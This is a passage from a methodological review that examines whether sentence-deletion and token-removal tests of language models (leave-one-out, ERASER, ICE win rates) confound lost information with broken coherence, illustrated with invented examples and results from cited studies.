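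However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of broken reference. "He" carries less information than "the stranger", so the models also lost content. The human readers had seen the intact texts, so a worse fit means the models' expectations had moved away from those of an informed reader. A worse fit doesn't show whether a model's response to a question would have changed.

### Removing one sentence at a time

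Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used a leave-one-out procedure. From 20 pieces of English fiction and 20 TED talk transcripts, Barenholtz took the roughly 1,000 tokens before a short target passage and removed each sentence in turn. Barenholtz then measured the target's perplexity, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity is the exponentiated average surprisal per token, so a higher value means the passage is less probable.

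Removing a sentence within 32 tokens of the target raised the target's perplexity about 90% of the time. Removing one more than 500 tokens away raised it 55–60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if the effects were random. Both figures reflect the loss of the sentence's information as well as any damage to neighbouring sentences.

If dangling references mattered a great deal, removing sentences that introduce people and things should have a larger effect than removing other sentences at the same distance from the target. Barenholtz compared sentences at equal distances in 15 documents of each kind. In the talks, a sentence's position in the context made no difference. In fiction, the first one or two sentences had an extra influence of about 0.05, roughly a tenth of an average sentence's influence. Barenholtz considers this consistent with an effect of removing sentences that introduce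 recurring characters or things.

That effect is small, but it is an average, and removing the one sentence that names a character could have a much larger effect. The context for this analysis was a 25-sentence window that seems to have begun partway through a text, so its first sentence may not have introduced anyone. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) gives some reason to expect larger effects in particular cases. Giving a model the names of the central people or things in a text, those a summary would mention, lowered the surprisal of the surrounding text. This effect was stronger in texts that keep to one topic than in conversations that move between topics.

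Barenholtz also shuffled whole sentences while keeping the words within each sentence in order. For context more than about 100 tokens before the target, the original order was hardly better than a random one, although having the sentences there still helped. This suggests that a break mostly affects predictions about what comes soon after it. In a typical deletion test, the response comes after the whole context, so most breaks are some distance away and their effect may be small. But predicting the next lines of a novel is different from answering a question about it, which can depend on a single sentence hundreds of tokens back.

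### Gross disorder and subtler damage

Earlier experiments found that models distinguish a text from a thoroughly scrambled version more easily than from a slightly damaged one. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) tested a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters on 1,871 five-sentence stories. When they shuffled all five sentences, the shuffled story had higher surprisal than the original 86% of the time. When they shuffled only the first four, the unchanged ending had higher surprisal than in the original story only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

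The 50% figure is more relevant here because a deletion test also measures a fixed piece of text after a damaged context. That figure may understate the model's sensitivity, since Beyer and colleagues found on inspection that some endings still followed quite well from the shuffled story.

They also swapped connectives in speeches from the European Parliament and measured the surprisal of the words that followed. When "since" meant "from that time on", a wrong connective raised the surprisal in at least 94% of cases. When "since" meant "because", the figure ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the substitute. The model thus reacted less reliably to damaged causal links, which arguments tend to depend on.

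Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, varied the amount of damage by cutting texts of up to 20 sentences into blocks of different sizes and shuffling them, keeping the sentence order within each block. Larger blocks mean fewer breaks, because a 20-sentence text has 19 joins between single sentences but only 3 between blocks of five. They counted how often a medium-sized GPT-2 gave the shuffled version a lower probability than the original.

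| Texts | Blocks of one sentence | Blocks of five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| News, people | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| News, GPT-2 | 95.3% | 85.3% |
| Legislation, GPT-2 | 98.7% | 94.5% |
| Reddit posts, GPT-2 | 89.5% | 53.8% |

Deleting one sentence from the middle of a text creates only one new join, fewer than any of these shuffles does. A model like this GPT-2 would probably give an even weaker signal for such a deletion, at least in informal writing. People hardly did worse with the larger blocks, but they took about 40% longer to decide.

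### Do larger models fill the gaps?

GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. A much larger model might infer what is missing, as readers do, and barely react to a gap. The pronoun experiment includes a small test of this idea. To check that their altered texts were still comprehensible, Kajikawa and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large model from 2026, 60 comprehension questions about a set of stories. It answered all 60 correctly from the originals, 55 from the version without recurring names and 54 from the control. The questions were new, but the stories are public, so the model may have memorized some of them during training.

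Models can also infer an unstated presupposition, as people do. Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, asked whether "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" implies that Theo has a wife. Formal theories predict only the conclusion that he has one if he hates sonnets, but people conclude that he has one regardless. The four models' answers broadly matched people's. Azin and colleagues had first trained the models on similar examples with human labels, and they attribute this result to shallow pattern matching. Whatever the mechanism, a model that infers that Theo has a wife should be less likely to react when a deletion removes the sentence that introduced her.

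Larger models can tolerate far more disorder than one deletion causes. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of chains of thought, the reasoning text that models write before answering, and tested whether models could still extract the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 lost no accuracy. But if one line of the reasoning states the conclusion, a model can find it in any order.

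In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. All 18 models they tested, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, did better on average when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays or papers. This shows that the coherence of the surrounding text affects a model's answers, and that breaking it can help. But the hidden sentence made sense by itself, so the result is little evidence about sentences that depend on earlier ones, such as one that begins with "he".

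Other studies found clear reactions to order. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that shuffling the input changed the performance of both models tested, and that longer inputs were more vulnerable. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) describes yes-or-no puzzles based on several people's statements. Shuffling the statements lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 16.48 points but raised GPT-4o's by 8.14. GPT-4o's gain does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because it answered "yes" less often after the shuffling and "no" was the right answer to most of the puzzles.

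The GPT-4o result is a reason to be cautious about all the accuracy figures above. Average accuracy can stay the same when some answers become correct and others become wrong, and an answer's probability can change a lot without the answer changing. A leave-one-out score would reflect both kinds of change. A model could therefore lose no accuracy on shuffled text and still react strongly enough to matter for a deletion test.

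Models are also limited in how well they infer missing links. Readers who see "the door" after "a house" assume it belongs to that house, a connection linguists call bridging. *GUMBridge* (2025) collected 5,700 such cases from 24 kinds of English text and reports that even state-of-the-art models still have difficulty identifying them. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) asked models for the most plausible cause of an event in a story. Larger models tended to name a possible cause about as often as people did when the story described it as still in progress. When the story described it as completed, models of every size named it less often than people did.

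### From surprisal to answers

A model's predictions can change at the point where a text stops making sense, even if what the model writes later changes little. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used 25 pairs of stories. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions, but only the incoherent version says earlier that she is a vegetarian. All six models tested, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, gave the critical sentence (here, the cheeseburger order) a higher perplexity in the incoherent version. In the two largest models, the perplexity roughly doubled.

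The models' explicit judgements were much less sensitive. On a scale from 1 to 7, Llama-3.1-70B rated the coherent stories 6.47 for coherence and the incoherent ones 4.61, the widest gap among the six models. Four of the models had a gap of less than one point. The two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not reliably do better, and one of them treated harmless details as contradictions.

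The models' internal trace of the contradiction also faded. A classifier reading their internal states could separate the two versions with 80–96% accuracy just after the critical sentence, but only 60–82% at the end of the story. A deletion test measures the model at the end, where the response begins, so little of the initial reaction may reach the response. But de Langis and colleagues point out that the information may stay at the position of the critical sentence, where later computation can still access it. Their stories also contain contradictions, which are harder to explain away than a missing sentence.

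It is still unknown how strongly current large models react to broken coherence. De Langis and colleagues left out proprietary models because their method needs access to internal states, and the commercial models in the shuffling studies date from 2025 or earlier. Barenholtz deleted one sentence at a time, but used an 8-billion-parameter model and did not ask it any questions. A direct measurement would compare two deletions that remove equally important facts from the same prompt, where one leaves a pronoun with nothing to refer to and the other leaves the remaining text coherent.

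## When does broken coherence lead to a wrong conclusion about reliance?

Broken coherence leads to a wrong conclusion when an experimenter mistakes its effect on the model's output for evidence that the model used the deleted information. The passage about John and Charlie from Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a model reads the passage, is asked who sometimes visits San Francisco, and answers "Charlie". An experimenter wants to know whether the model relied on the statement that Charlie lives in New York. The probabilities in the table are invented.

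| Text the model receives | Probability of "Charlie" |
|---|---|
| John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco. | 0.95 |
| John lives in Boston. He sometimes visits San Francisco. | 0.02 |
| John lives in Boston. Charlie sometimes visits San Francisco. | 0.94 |

Deleting the sentence about Charlie's home gives it a leave-one-out score of log 0.95 − log 0.02 = 3.86, which would usually be taken to mean that the model relied on it heavily. The last text also lacks this sentence, but the experimenter has replaced "He" with "Charlie", and the score is only 0.01. This is a repaired deletion, in which the experimenter deletes a sentence and then rewrites its neighbours so that every reference and connective still works. Charlie's home had almost no influence on the answer, and the model needed the sentence only to work out who "he" was.

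### Three effects in one score

Deleting a sentence can change a model's output in three ways. It removes the information in the sentence, it can change the meaning of the remaining text, and it can leave a text so unnatural that the model reacts to its oddness. To separate these effects, the experimenter needs two more texts besides the original and the shortened one. One is the repaired deletion. The other is a restatement, a natural text that spells out what the shortened version now means. Here the restatement would be "John lives in Boston. John sometimes visits San Francisco." With p for the probability of the original response:

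lost information = log p(original) − log p(repaired)

changed meaning = log p(repaired) − log p(restatement)

unnatural text = log p(restatement) − log p(shortened)

The three differences add up to the leave-one-out score. If the restatement also gives "Charlie" a probability of 0.02, the differences are 0.01, 3.85 and 0. Nearly all of the score then comes from the change in what "he" means, and none comes from unnatural text, since the shortened version is ordinary English.

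A different question can produce the opposite split. Suppose that Joan, not John, lives in Boston, and the model has to predict where Joan lives. Deleting Charlie's sentence, which is irrelevant to the answer, leaves "Joan lives in Boston. He sometimes visits San Francisco", and the probability of "Boston" falls from 0.97 to 0.88. Replacing "He" with "A man" brings it back to 0.97, so the dangling pronoun accounts for the whole score of 0.10.

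These effects are rarely easy to separate in real texts. A repair can add new information, and some broken texts have no clear meaning to restate. The effects can also interact, and then their sizes depend on the order in which the experimenter measures them.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, draw almost the same distinction for components inside a model. Researchers often test a component by replacing its value with something uninformative, such as zero, and measuring how much worse the model does. Li and Janson say the replacement can lower performance by deleting information, by making the model treat the input as a different input, or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They therefore search for the constant value that lowers performance least. Any replacement chosen without regard to the input removes the same information,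 so if one lowers performance more than another, the difference must come from the other two effects.

They tried this on a small GPT-2 that had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, substituting the least harmful value did only 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero, and 17.7% as much as substituting values from other random inputs. Most of the damage in the cruder tests therefore came from something other than lost information. The proportions may be quite different for deleted sentences, but side effects can account for most of a score of this kind.

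### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

The score of 3.86 greatly overstates how much the model used the fact about New York. The same kind of damage can also make a score too low. For example, the model is given the passage "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in Boston. He has two children" and asked where the man with two children lives. It reads "he" as Charlie, looks up Charlie's city and answers "Boston" with a probability of 0.95.

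Without Charlie's sentence, "he" means John, who also lives in Boston. The probability is now 0.96, and the score is −0.01. An experimenter would conclude that the model had ignored a sentence that it had in fact used. A repaired deletion, "John lives in Boston. Charlie has two children", leaves Charlie's city unknown. If the probability of "Boston" then falls to 0.30, the score is 1.15. (These numbers are invented too.)

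Accommodation can also make a score too low, as with "stopped" in the sentence about China's metals. The response can restore deleted information too. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a response gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34. The test for his age keeps the earlier part of the response fixed, including the birth year, so deleting the birth year from the context may make no difference to the age, even though the age ultimately came from the context.

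The most common cause of low scores may be that the document repeats the answer. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long documents with charts and tables, using benchmarks that list where each answer appears. In one document, the answer to a question about voters was 92%, which appeared in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark listed only the first chart. In their main test sample, 19.5% of questions had at least one unlisted copy of the answer. For questions of this kind that a model had answered correctly, Yuan and colleagues covered up either the listed places or every place they had found.

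| Model | Still correct with listed places covered | Still correct with every known place covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Between 41% and 56% of the answers thus depended on a fact that the narrower test would have marked as unnecessary. When the key figure appeared only in the listed place, covering it left 11–33% of answers correct. The percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 questions with copies, but the gap is large for all four. Even with every known copy covered, GPT-6.1 Sol answered about half of the questions, perhaps from memory, by inference from the rest of the document, or from copies that Yuan and colleagues had missed.

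Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that researchers often conflate: whether the answer requires a particular place in the text, whether it depends on the fact stated there at all, and which place the model used. Covering one place tests only the first, and covering every place that states the fact tests the second. If two places state the same fact, neither procedure can show which one the model used.

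Trinh and colleagues detect repeated information by combining accuracy-based versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If a model answers correctly from a few passages alone and still answers correctly when they are removed, the rest of the context probably supplies the same information. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme result for prompts full of repeated material, where scores based on altering the input concentrated on the question, the only part that nothing else could replace.

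### Confident answers to broken text

Deletion tests also assume that a model's confidence falls when text it needs is removed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed that this assumption can fail badly. They repeatedly removed the least important remaining word from an input for as long as the model kept its prediction.

In one case, a model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph. After the procedure reduced the question to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers, by contrast, scored 80.58 out of 100 on reading comprehension with the original questions and 31.72 with the reduced ones.

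Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence, which they attribute to training that never taught the models to be unsure about input unlike their training data. They also found that a word's importance could change abruptly as they deleted other words. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they deleted one more word.

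In another example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named the practice grounds of two teams. The procedure removed "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues argue that a low leave-one-out score for "Broncos" is not a fault of the method, because it shows that the model neglects the word. They may be right, but the deletion doesn't prove it, because the model could have used "Broncos" when the word was there and relied on other cues when it was gone. Asking about the Panthers, the other team, would distinguish these cases. The models were also small, specialised networks, so the result is more a warning about the method than a description of current models.

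In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) developed this worry into an argument about what explanations communicate. They first argue that if someone alters the input to a single trained model and the output changes, there is "no ambiguity" about the cause. They therefore reject the familiar objection that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was off-distribution. A model trained on such inputs, they add, would be a different model.

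In their own objection, Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a piece of input as evidence. But if an input resembles nothing in the training data, the model has not learned how to respond to it, so its response depends largely on the designer's choices and the random numbers training started from. An explanation built on such responses conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term from earlier work on explanations.

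They illustrate this with a model trained to judge single words as positive or negative. An experimenter scores each word by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in training. The score is the model's output for the word minus its output for the placeholder, which it had no data to learn. Suppose two copies of the model, trained on the same words from different random starts, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the placeholder 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The score for "superb" is then 0.45 in one copy and 0.05 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

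This argument is strongest for placeholders and for texts that have lost most of their words. It is weaker for "John lives in Boston. He sometimes visits San Francisco", because a model will have seen many texts like it, so its response should depend little on random starting values. Hase and colleagues' remedy, training on incomplete inputs, would not help much here. Even though the text looks natural, the score is still misleading in the sense they describe, because people will take it to be about where Charlie lives when it is really about a pronoun.

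### Is supplying a referent a kind of reliance?

A defender of deletion scores can reply that supplying a referent is a real causal contribution. The model answered "Charlie" because a sentence named Charlie just before "He", and no reader could give that answer without it. On this view, 3.86 is the correct score for the sentence, and it is a mistake to count only the fact the sentence states. The repaired deletion seems harmless only because the experimenter put the name "Charlie" back.

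Whether broken coherence leads to a wrong conclusion depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know which sentences the model can't do without, for whatever reason, and deleting sentences measures that. An auditor who suspects a bank's model of using applicants' addresses needs to know whether the address itself affects the decision. Suppose an application reads "Maria Ruiz lives in Newark. She has never missed a payment." Deleting the first sentence removes the address, but it also leaves "She" with no one to refer to. If approval becomes less likely, that is poor evidence that the model used the address, because the lost reference could also explain the change.

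Part of the score for Charlie's sentence is hard to defend even as a measure of what the sentence contributes, because deleting the sentence both removes the right referent for "He" and supplies a wrong one. Suppose the question is whether Charlie ever visits San Francisco. With the full passage, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. If the passage says that Joan lives in Boston, the deletion leaves "He" with no referent in the passage, and the model may guess from the name in the question that "He" means Charlie, which puts "yes" at, say, 0.60. If the passage says that John lives there instead, the remaining text seems to be about John, and "yes" falls to 0.10.

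With these invented numbers, losing the referent accounts for 0.46 of the score, and gaining a false referent accounts for another 1.79. One could say that Charlie's sentence contributed by preventing a misreading, but few people would call that reliance.

### Does an intervention have to look natural?

Another reply is that an experiment can be valid however strange its inputs look. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue this for models that take a fixed list of inputs, such as a person's age and income. To drop an input, the experimenter has to replace it with other values. Drawing values that fit the remaining inputs keeps every example realistic. Janzing and colleagues instead defend drawing values without regard to the other inputs, even if this produces combinations that never occur in reality. They point out that a model's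 inputs cause its output, however those inputs are related in the outside world, so an experimenter testing one input has to be able to change it independently of the others.

Their example is a function that takes two inputs, A and B, and returns A. In the data, A and B are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. Suppose both are 1. The disputed method, the Shapley value, considers every order in which one could learn the inputs and averages how much learning a given input changes the expected output across those orders.

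- With realistic values, learning B first reveals that A is 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Learning B after A changes nothing. B therefore gets a score of 1/4, although the function ignores it.
- With values drawn independently, learning B reveals nothing about A. The expected output does not change in either order, and B gets 0, as it should.

The same problem can arise with text. Suppose every review in a collection ends with a star rating that agrees with its verdict, and a model reads only the stars. A method that required natural text would restore a matching rating whenever it kept the verdict, so it would attribute the effect of the stars to the verdict.

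Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that critics object to independent values because they force the model to judge "impossible data points". They conclude that whether to use independent values depends on the application. In a model of loan defaults, they changed hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring inputs to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from independent values, because those scores identified inputs that the model used.

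Their other example was a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real gene measurements but simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 using scores from realistic values, because those scores spread credit to related genes that the model happened not to use. Chen and colleagues describe scores from realistic values as true to the data and the other kind as true to the model.

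This debate seems to favour deletion, however odd the resulting text, because a deletion test is about the model. But Janzing and colleagues' argument establishes only that the effect of deletion is real and causal, not that it shows what the model relied on in the original text. The experiments in both papers used linear models, in which changing an input by a given amount has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. In a language model, the effect can depend on the rest of the text. The model may process a broken text in a way that it never processes an intact one, and the effect of deletion is then a poor guide to what happened in the original.

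*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for experiments that alter a model's internal states. It shows that common methods often push those states outside their natural range. This is harmless when the difference has no effect on the rest of the network. It is "pernicious" when it activates pathways that ordinary inputs never activate, since the model can then produce the expected output by an abnormal route. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being tested, so the same alteration can be harmless for a claim about the model's output but misleading for a claim about how one layer works.

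Whether an alteration looks natural is a poor test of which case applies. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, designed to stay inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. They then altered the models' internal states and checked which alterations produced the intended answer only through a planted pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from natural states were worse than guessing at finding these cases, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where chance is 0.5. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. The misleading alterations were, if anything, closer to the natural states than the others.

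In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successes that depended on such abnormal activity, so it may be uncommon in practice. But their check could miss subtler cases, and on a grammar task, about 30% of the successes from one type of alteration in Qwen2.5-7B were suspicious. These findings concern internal states, but deleting text presents a similar difficulty, because the fluent passage about John is more misleading than an obviously broken one.

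Most of the disagreement disappears once each side states its estimand.

| Question about the model | Texts to compare | When a plain deletion gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if this sentence is missing from the prompt? | The original and the original without that sentence | Always |
| Did the output depend on what this sentence states? | The original and a repaired deletion | When no other sentence depends on the deleted one |
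| Did the output depend on this fact, wherever it appears? | The original and a repaired text with no copy of the fact | When no other sentence depends on the deleted one or repeats the fact |
| What has the model learned to treat as evidence? | Texts of a kind that was common in training | When the shortened text is of that kind and keeps its meaning |

Janzing and colleagues are right about the question in the top row, as is the defender who counts a referent as a contribution, and Hase and colleagues are right about the question in the bottom row. Claims that a model "relied on" a fact usually concern the questions in the two middle rows.

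### One token missing from a causal question

One experiment shows why the estimand matters. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues examined CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question combines a short story, a description of what causes what and, usually, some probabilities. They removed one token at a time from questions about overall probabilities and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model answered one question correctly every time, but its accuracy fell to about 0% when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". They take such results as a strong sign that models exploit superficial patterns in the questions.

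With 100 runs per version, chance can't explain a fall this large. GPT-5.2's answer also can't depend only on the causal structure of the problem, because removing "hard" leaves that structure unchanged. The result clearly answers the question in the top row of the table.

Deleting "hard" could have reversed the model's answer by changing the question's meaning, even if the model had not relied on the word as a superficial cue. The deletion leaves "-working", which is not a word. If "hard-working" also appears elsewhere in the question, the shortened text may seem to describe two different traits, which could lead the model to match the probabilities to the wrong traits. Confusion is a less likely explanation, since a confused model would probably give a mixture of answers, and this one reliably gave the opposite answer. However, a reliable reversal could come from either a changed meaning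 or a learned pattern.

A learned pattern could explain the reversal. Clarke and colleagues found in CLADDER's code that knowing which story a question uses is often enough to predict the answer. Perhaps "hard-working" helped GPT-5.2 to recognise the story, although the story's other words were still there. Replacing "hard-working" with "diligent" throughout would preserve the grammar and the causal problem. If the answer still reversed, that would be much stronger evidence that the model relied on a superficial cue.

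A comparison without deletion is better evidence for their conclusion. On another question, nearly identical except for its variable names, GPT-5.2 was right only 8% of the time with the text intact, so broken text can't explain the errors. Removing any of several tokens from this question raised accuracy to nearly 100%. However, this result may not apply to the model when it reasons. GPT-5.2 answered 74.9% of such questions correctly without written reasoning and 99.1% with it, so the 8% baseline suggests that the token experiment ran without reasoning.

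Clarke and colleagues also removed information that a formal solution needs. Removing the story's background, the causal description or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, although nobody could calculate the answers without the missing numbers. The researchers conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning.

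This inference is risky because the reliance score may be too low. The results show that the models can often guess the answer from the remaining text, but not that they were guessing when the information was there. A student who can do the calculation will also guess if the numbers are missing from the exam paper, and will often guess well if the questions follow a pattern.

The remaining evidence in the study doesn't depend on deletion. A simple classifier that saw only surface features, such as the length of the question and whether certain phrases appeared, answered 87% of CLADDER questions correctly, so a high score there doesn't require causal reasoning. The leading models scored close to 50% on CounterBench, a similar set of yes-or-no questions from another source. Even GPT-5.6 Sol with written reasoning, which had scored 93.5% on CLADDER, scored close to 50%. A gap that large might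 also point to a problem with the prompt or the answer key. The simple classifier, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models probably don't use the same combination of surface features.

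## How large is the distortion, and how can a study detect it?

Nobody has measured how much of a typical deletion score comes from broken coherence, but researchers have measured a related effect, how much the result changes when they remove the same words in a different way. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this in *ICE* for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models judged short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics, and whether one sentence follows from another, with up to 500 examples per task.

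Two explanation methods, one using attention weights and the other using gradients, each ranked the tokens in every example by importance. Gradients measure how sharply the prediction responds to a small change in a token's numerical representation. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20% of tokens, as a sufficiency test does, and removed the rest by either deletion or retrieval infill. Retrieval infill replaces each removed token with one from another example, avoiding tokens that would give away the answer.

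### Beating random words

ICE measures how much of the prediction survives with normalised score retention (NSR). With s for the score that the model gives its original prediction:

NSR = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

An NSR of 1 means the kept tokens support the prediction as well as the full text does, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. In the paper's example, a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 for an empty text. Attention selects the tokens "gorgeous" and "seductive".

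| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NSR | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The win rate compares the explanation with chance. Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random sets of tokens, each as large as the explanation, and treat them in the same way. An explanation that has a higher NSR than 46 of the 50 has a win rate of 92%. They call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near-random and anything below 50% anti-faithful. (They label the 68% in this example weakly faithful, although by these cut-offs it should count as faithful.)

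The random sets are a useful addition to the older scores. Deleting one removes as much text as deleting the explanation and leaves similar fragments behind, so general damage to the text is a less likely reason for a high win rate.

### Same words, different verdict

Changing the removal method moved the win rate across the 55% threshold in five of 28 comparisons of attention rankings (seven models on four tasks).

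| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2-2.6B, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |

The last row has the largest gap, at 44 points. In half of the 28 comparisons, though, the two win rates were within 3 points of each other, and only four differed by more than 10. Basu and Chakraborty's published confidence intervals extend about 2 to 6 points either way, so a change like LFM2's could be partly noise. The large gaps are also hard to predict. On the same sentence pairs, the gradient ranking for Llama-3.2-3B had a win rate of about 83% with both removal methods.

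Neither deletion nor infill is always stricter. On the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 comparisons. On long reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, including Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a severely damaged text, while infill preserves its length.

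Other choices can matter as much. In a check using GPT-2 on short reviews, replacing tokens with a placeholder gave attention a win rate of about 13%, while deleting them gave 59.8%. Rewording the instruction moved the win rate between 43.4% and 72.7%. GPT-2 classified only 52–74% of the reviews correctly, depending on the wording, so some of these win rates were measured when the model could barely do the task.

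Comparison with the random sets also showed that some explanations were worse than chance. Of 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method tested with deletion, 18 had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. Six of the 18 were above 47%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. One clear failure was on a review with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", where the gradient ranking for Llama-3.1-8B selected "a" but none of the three adjectives. Its win rate was 0% with both removal methods.

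### High raw scores, ordinary win rates

Basu and Chakraborty also compared ICE with the scores from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark, this time removing steps from models' written reasoning. They tested ten commercial and open models on six tasks with two scores, for a total of 120 configurations. They counted an ERASER score above 0.5 or an ICE win rate above 55% as positive. The results differed in 53 configurations (44%), and in 49 of those only ERASER's was positive.

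For example, Llama-70B had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on commonsense questions but a win rate of 19%. Removing the chosen steps changed the output greatly, but removing random steps usually changed it at least as much. But the 44% depends on the cut-offs, and DeYoung and colleagues used their scores to compare rankings, not to pass or fail them.

A low win rate also doesn't show that the model ignored the chosen steps. If an answer depends on every step of a calculation, removing any of them will do about the same damage, so no choice of steps can reliably beat a random one. The win rate only tests whether a ranking picks out the most influential steps.

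The size of the removed piece can also reverse the result. Basu and Chakraborty tested models on 50 mathematics problems using a necessity score, which measures how much removal matters. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 0.13 when they removed tokens and 0.80 when they removed whole steps. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same change lowered the score from 0.48 to 0.08. These figures are preliminary because there were so few problems.

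For larger models, Basu and Chakraborty combined two step-level scores into a "reasoning capacity", defined as necessity multiplied by one minus sufficiency. It is high when removing steps changes the answer and a few steps alone do not reproduce the original answer. On 500 mathematics problems, two unnamed models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.86, and a third, trained to follow instructions, scored 0.01. The third model was the most accurate, at 95%, but they call its written reasoning decorative.

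A companion paper, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), includes a comparison more directly relevant to coherence. For many of its 16 models, it reports how often the answer changed when one reasoning sentence was missing and how sensitive the answer was to shuffling all the sentences. Shuffling keeps every sentence but breaks many of the links between them.

| Model, on mathematics problems | Sensitivity to one missing sentence | Sensitivity to shuffled sentences |
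|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 84% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 2.4% |

In all ten models with both figures for mathematics, the figures were within 7 points of each other. Basu and Chakraborty take a high rate of changes after deletion as a sign of genuine step-by-step reasoning. They may be right, since real reasoning should also depend on order, but a model that reacts this strongly to disorder alone might also react to the gap left by a missing sentence, whatever the sentence said.

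On short film reviews, removing one sentence of the reasoning changed o4-mini's verdict 88.3% of the time. If the model had only lost its evidence and guessed between the two possible verdicts, about half of its guesses would have matched its first answer. Something else must have happened in many of these cases. Perhaps the shortened reasoning led the model to give no usable verdict.

### Why the gap is not a measure of broken coherence

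ICE's 44-point gap between deletion and infill shows how much the verdict depends on the removal method, not how much broken coherence distorts it. Both methods scramble the text token by token. "Gorgeous seductive" and "gorgeous a seductive an" are equally far from being sentences, and neither contains a pronoun that could refer to the wrong person. If both methods did the same damage to discourse, the gap would be zero however large the damage was.

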